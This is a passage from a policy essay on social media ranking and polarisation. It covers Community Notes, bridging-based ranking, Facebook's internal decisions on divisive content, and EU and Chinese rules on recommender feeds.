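Meta says its Community Notes programme has over 1.4 million contributors, who have produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that readers can tell little from these figures about whether the programme works. There is about one note for every 28 contributors. The number of people who saw a note doesn't show whether they saw it in time, or whether it changed what they believed or shared.

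The Oversight Board advised Meta to keep the programme out of countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or continuing conflicts, at least until it could show that its safeguards worked. In June 2026 Meta agreed to implement the advice in part. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promises to update the Board on the criteria it uses but does not commit to excluding any particular country.

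TikTok and YouTube have piloted similar features, as Laprevotte notes.

### Ranking a whole feed by agreement

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) generalised the idea behind Community Notes as "bridging-based ranking", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A feed could use agreement between opposing groups to order all its posts, not just to choose notes.

One simple way to do this is to estimate what share of each side would approve of a post and multiply the two shares. The shares below are invented.

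| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Plan for local policing | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The insult has a higher average approval than the policing plan because the left likes it so much. Multiplying the two sides' approval shares instead puts the plan ahead, because a post then needs some support from both sides to score well.

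A feed can't collect ratings the way Community Notes does. R Street counted 908 contributor ratings for every human-written note that X displayed. A platform ranking millions of new posts would have to rely on likes, which people don't always use to show approval, or on a model's predictions. The experimental feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used predictions.

A feed ranked by bridging would also move a post down when the two sides can't agree on it, whereas Community Notes leaves a post as it is when they can't agree on a note. The rule that leaves an inflammatory election post uncorrected could therefore hide it from most people if a platform used it to rank the feed.

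### Bland posts and majority views

The dog comes first in the table under either method, but multiplying increases its lead over the policing plan from 1.7 times to 2.8 times. A feed that rewards agreement may fill up with pets and recipes, leaving little room for politics. Results from Community Notes suggest that this risk is real, since contributors from both sides agree about scams far more often than about elections. A platform could reduce the problem by ranking political posts only against one another and keeping their share of the feed fixed. But an early campaign for an unpopular cause would still rank low, even if it was polite and accurate.

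Bridging can also favour the majority. In the earlier example it protected five raters from being outvoted by 95, but only because the five were on the other side of the divide that the model had learned. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 raters belong to a country's ethnic majority and ten to a minority, with both groups evenly split between left and right. The majority raters give an average of 0.8 to a note that makes a misleading claim about the minority, and the minority raters all give it 0. The overall average is 0.72, so with β0 at 0.2 the note has a βn of about 0.52 and a θn near 0. It meets both conditions for display because the model treats the minority's objection as random disagreement.

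The Oversight Board raises this danger for countries where people are divided by religion, language or caste as well as by party. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses only one dimension in its model to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real divisions, and expects to add more as its data grow. An expert who advised the Board pointed out that the model will learn whatever divide best explains the ratings, which could be how people feel about a football star. The results from 13 countries make that less of a worry where politics is the main divide. But the researchers compared the model with political positions, so they might not have noticed a minority whose concerns cut across the parties.

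Rewarding contributors for matching the final verdicts may make this worse. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that someone who backs a note that X later classes as unhelpful may also receive negative feedback. A contributor who wants to keep writing notes therefore has a reason to guess what others will say instead of giving an honest minority opinion.

### Notes and polarisation

Research on Community Notes has mostly been about whether the notes are accurate and whether they slow the spread of misleading posts. Neither measures hostility, and an insult may contain no claim that a note could correct. A note under an opponent's post might make readers feel better about the system, or it might confirm their belief that the other side lies.

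*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) measured a kind of polarisation among the contributors themselves. Until the end of February 2022, Twitter chose notes by the share of raters who found them helpful. It then switched to the bridging algorithm and told contributors about the change. The study compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after.

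After the switch, contributors' estimated positions were less sharply divided into two camps. The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. Contributors became more critical of one another, with the share of negative relationships rising from 32% to 39%, but their criticism followed party lines less predictably. A score for how neatly they split into two opposing groups, where 1 is a perfect split, fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

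The programme was also gaining new contributors and changing in other ways at the time, so the algorithm may not be the cause. The results were similar for people who had taken part in both periods, so the newcomers are less likely to explain them. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

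Bertani and colleagues measured how people rated notes, not how they felt about the other party. A contributor who dislikes Republicans as much as ever may still approve a Republican's note because it is accurate, or because approving notes that are likely to succeed helps them earn the right to write their own.

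## Who decides what the feed is for

Raters, volunteers and surveyed users can correct a feed only as far as the company lets them. Managers at X decided that a note needs support from both sides, and managers at Meta decided that a note wouldn't affect how widely a post can spread. Leaked documents and public statements show how Facebook's managers used this power over ranking. Laws in the European Union and China have recently begun to limit that power.

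### Proposals that Facebook's managers weakened

In 2017 and 2018, some Facebook staff looked for ways to make the platform less divisive. The Wall Street Journal reporters Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman described what became of the staff's ideas in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). One proposal, called "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the reach of posts made popular by a small number of hyperactive users.

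Executives examined such proposals in a review that staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of public policy, objected that Sparing Sharing would be unfair to people who were merely enthusiastic. Some proposals would also have affected conservatives more, because Facebook had more highly partisan accounts and publishers on the far right than the far left. Republicans were already accusing the company of bias. According to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg approved Sparing Sharing but cut its strength by 80%.

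Facebook's vice-president for integrity, Guy Rosen, replied that the article had picked out a couple of rejected ideas and ignored what the company had done. His examples included the 2018 decision to favour posts from friends and family, though that same change had prompted BuzzFeed's complaint about divisive posts. According to *Fueling the Fire*, a report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Facebook has also disputed that it worsens polarisation, saying that social science doesn't support the claim.

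Fear of being accused of bias was therefore an obstacle, as well as lost advertising revenue. It gives a company a reason to reject any rule that affects one party more, even if the rule is the same for both.

### Politics without comments and shares

Facebook later took a simpler step and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. The results appear in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri that draws on leaked documents and press reports. Angry reactions to political posts fell by more than half, and bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also decreased. Visits to Facebook fell by 0.18%.

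The company's public account was more modest. In August 2021 it said it was testing less emphasis on these signals because some kinds of engagement were a better guide than others to what people valued. Neither account includes a measure of how users felt about their political opponents, and fewer angry clicks may mean only that people saw fewer infuriating posts.

Facebook accepted a small loss of visits in this case, so its managers don't always put engagement first. But they could see the loss in their own data within weeks, while an effect on polarisation would have taken a large survey to detect. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that when business results are easy to measure and social effects are hard to, even well-meaning companies will tend to assume the two don't conflict.

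In 2023 the Journal reported that Facebook had tried demoting political content in general. This reduced views of reputable news publishers more than views of less trusted ones, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool also fell. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in 2022.

### The election measures of 2020

Facebook's temporary changes around the 2020 election, which complicated the Meta experiments, show how quickly managers can alter a feed. The New York Times reported that November that Zuckerberg had agreed, a few days after the vote, to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. The change made large news organisations more visible and highly partisan pages on both sides less visible. Some employees asked whether it could stay, but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

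The Times also described a test of a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world". Demoting those posts reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried a weaker version that didn't reduce visits, and managers approved it. This is clearer evidence of a commercial limit than what happened to Sparing Sharing, because the company kept the correction but weakened it until visits no longer fell.

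Facebook lifted many of its emergency measures after the election and restored some on 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol. The company said it had adjusted the measures as its information about the risks changed, and that the people who broke the law were responsible for the attack. A fair argument for keeping such measures temporary is that ranking posts lower by broad criteria also hides harmless ones. But if a company considers a calmer feed necessary only in an emergency, users get the more hostile one the rest of the time.

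### Meta's reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and bring back more political content. Kaplan, by then in charge of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that Meta had reduced political posts since 2021 because users had asked for fewer, but that this had been "a pretty blunt approach". Facebook would now treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, using signals such as likes and views to predict what each person wanted.

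Kaplan argued mainly that Meta was making mistakes, estimating that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been errors. He also said that fact-checkers had shown political bias in choosing what to check. Critics pointed to the timing, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats against him, Trump answered "Probably".

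The announcement alone doesn't show why Meta made the changes, but their effect on human correction is clearer. Community Notes replaced fact-checkers whose ratings could lead Meta to demote a post. Meta also reduced political content and later brought it back, without giving outsiders a vote, and justified both decisions by what users wanted. It based the reduction on what people had told the company, and the return partly on what they looked at.

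### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some say over feeds through four duties it places on platforms. Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those run by small companies. The other articles in the table apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Articles | Enforcement up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
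| Explain the main ranking criteria, and let users easily switch between any options on offer | 27 | Dutch courts ordered Meta to preserve users' choices |
| Offer at least one feed without profiling | 38 | Same case |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections | 34, 35 | Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on well-being, and an investigation of X |
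| Give researchers access to data | 40 | A fine for X, partly for failing to do so |

The law doesn't require companies to rank by anything other than engagement. Article 34 doesn't list polarisation as a risk, though a regulator could treat it as a threat to civic discourse. In November 2025 a board of EU and national regulators listed threats to civic discourse, including algorithmic amplification, among the recurring risks on large platforms, according to eucrim, a European law journal.

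### The Dutch case against Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them and the apps kept switching them back to profiled feeds. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to Ireland's regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked a court in Amsterdam for an urgent order before the Dutch election of 29 October.

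The court ruled for the group on 2 October. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep users' choice when they switched sections or closed the app. The judges reasoned that choosing such a feed takes a deliberate action, and that opening another section isn't a decision to undo it. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, notes that Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users waited longer. The changes came too late for the election because an appeal court had suspended the order until the end of December.

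In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but said it would pursue them in a separate case. In May Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

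The order covers only Dutch users. Meta argued that the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. But as of July 2026, when Fabbri was writing, the Commission had issued no official interpretation of Article 27's requirements.

The case protects users' freedom to choose, which the court considered important for its own sake. It probably won't reduce polarisation much, because most people ignore ranking controls and the large experiments with chronological feeds found no detectable effect on affective polarisation. The economist Kalra (2025) simulated other interventions with a model of a revenue-driven algorithm and similarly concludes that piecemeal regulation of algorithms has limits, especially when users' behaviour is hard to change.

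### Engagement ranking under investigation

In recent cases, the Commission has gone beyond user choice and challenged the goal of the ranking. In July 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to deal with the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. Among other changes, it wants their recommendations to be "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). The article also questions whether it is legal to announce such findings before a final decision.

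On 6 November the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about TikTok's "For You" feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Officials examined about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They were concerned that long runs of videos about sadness or body image can harm people even if each video is harmless. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

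TikTok can still contest the finding, but could face a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue if the Commission confirms it. The KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone.

These cases concern mental health, but the same reasoning could apply to political hostility, because one insulting post may do little harm but hundreds may do more. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok's risk report supported its rating partly with figures on videos it had removed, although its main safeguard was supposed to limit repetition among videos it allowed. The same problem would arise with political hostility, since a platform could report how much hate speech it deleted without revealing how often its feed promoted legal posts expressing contempt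 for the other party.

Even a feed that follows users' stated preferences might not be the one that people worried about polarisation want, because users may ask for a feed without their opponents.

X seems the platform most likely to face a case about politics. The Commission began investigating X's recommendations in December 2023 and extended the inquiry to the new system based on Grok in January 2026. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct its violations (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

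The current investigation of X also covers sexualised images of children that users made with Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators can achieve on more contested content if they can't enforce the law in a case like that. Political hostility is among the most contested kinds of content, because the posts are usually legal and elected politicians write some of them.

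### China's rules on manual intervention

Article 11 of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, requires companies to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice. It also requires them to display information that fits "mainstream values" prominently on home screens, trending lists and pop-up windows. Under Article 17, they must let users switch off personalised recommendations.

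China's right to switch off personalisation resembles the European one on paper. Manual intervention, however, can serve whoever directs it. In China it is meant to promote content in line with official values, whereas the corrections that researchers tested in the United States were meant to reduce hostility between political parties. China has no legal opposition party whose supporters could object.

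### Whether choosing less hostility is an intrusion

People who want platforms to demote hostile posts often argue as follows:

1. A feed can't show every post first, so something has to determine the order.
2. Every order favours somebody. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and engagement ranking favours people who provoke replies.
3. A company that knows the effects of its ranking and keeps it has chosen those effects, just as it would by changing it.
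4. Choosing a less hostile feed is therefore no special intrusion.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third doesn't distinguish between kinds of rule. Cutting the weight of replies applies the same rule to every post, whatever it says. A classifier for partisan hostility sorts posts by what they say about politics, and somebody has to define what counts as hostile. Facebook's decision to stop using comments and shares to rank political posts falls between the two, because the company had to identify political posts but not decide which were hostile. The argument therefore supports changing weights more strongly than it supports classifying opinions.

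Opponents start from the danger of that definition:

1. There is no agreed meaning of "divisive", and protest often makes people angry.
2. Whoever defines the word can use it to bury criticism.
3. Demotion is hard to notice, so authors and readers may not know that it has happened.
4. Users never agreed to it.
5. Companies should therefore not rank posts by how divisive they are.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri answer the first premise by distinguishing constructive from destructive conflict. People in a constructive conflict may want incompatible things but still recognise each other's dignity. A post demanding that a minister resign over a corrupt contract would meet that standard, but one calling the minister's voters vermin would not. Stray's goal in an earlier paper, *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), was likewise to make conflict more constructive, not to suppress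 it.

The distinction protects a lot of protest, but some cases are difficult, such as when a persecuted group describes its persecutors in terms that a classifier reads as contempt. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself warns that moderation often harms the minorities it is supposed to protect, and says that platforms shouldn't have the power to judge which side of a conflict is right.

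China's rules show that the second premise isn't far-fetched. The DSA helps a little with the third. It requires platforms to tell users when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules, but not when a post ranks low for other reasons.

The fourth premise, lack of consent, is a reason to ask people how they want their feeds ranked. It doesn't justify keeping engagement ranking until someone asks them, because users didn't agree to the weights that Twitter gave to replies or Facebook gave to angry reactions either.

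### Who could set the goal

One proposal is to make the criteria public. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri compare platforms with buildings, whose designers follow safety standards that society sets. Companies would help to develop measures of destructive conflict, because they have the data, but outsiders would have to agree to them. The researchers advise against making such a measure the algorithm's main objective, since optimising too hard for an imperfect measure exploits its flaws. Publishing the criteria also makes it easier for creators and companies to cheat. The Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret for that reason, so it might work to publish the standard but withhold some of the tests.

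A company could guard against a biased definition by testing its criteria with people from both parties and using only those on which Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed. The definition could still affect the two parties' feeds unequally. In the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a somewhat larger share of political posts counted as hostile in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. A platform that applied one standard to everybody would therefore demote a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds, and it would need two standards to demote equal shares. Facebook's managers faced much the same choice over Sparing Sharing, and a public rule agreed in advance would at least have made it harder for them to settle the matter quietly.

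Letting users choose what their feed is for avoids imposing one purpose on everyone. But few people change their settings, so whoever picks the default still decides for most users.

A citizen panel could choose the default feed. Organisers would select ordinary people at random, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask, for example, how many visits a platform should give up for fewer hostile posts. Meta tried something similar on another subject in December 2022, when it brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries for online discussions of bullying in virtual reality. The company chose the topic and was free to ignore the answers. A company could also ignore a panel on ranking unless a law or a public commitment bound it to act on the panel's decision.
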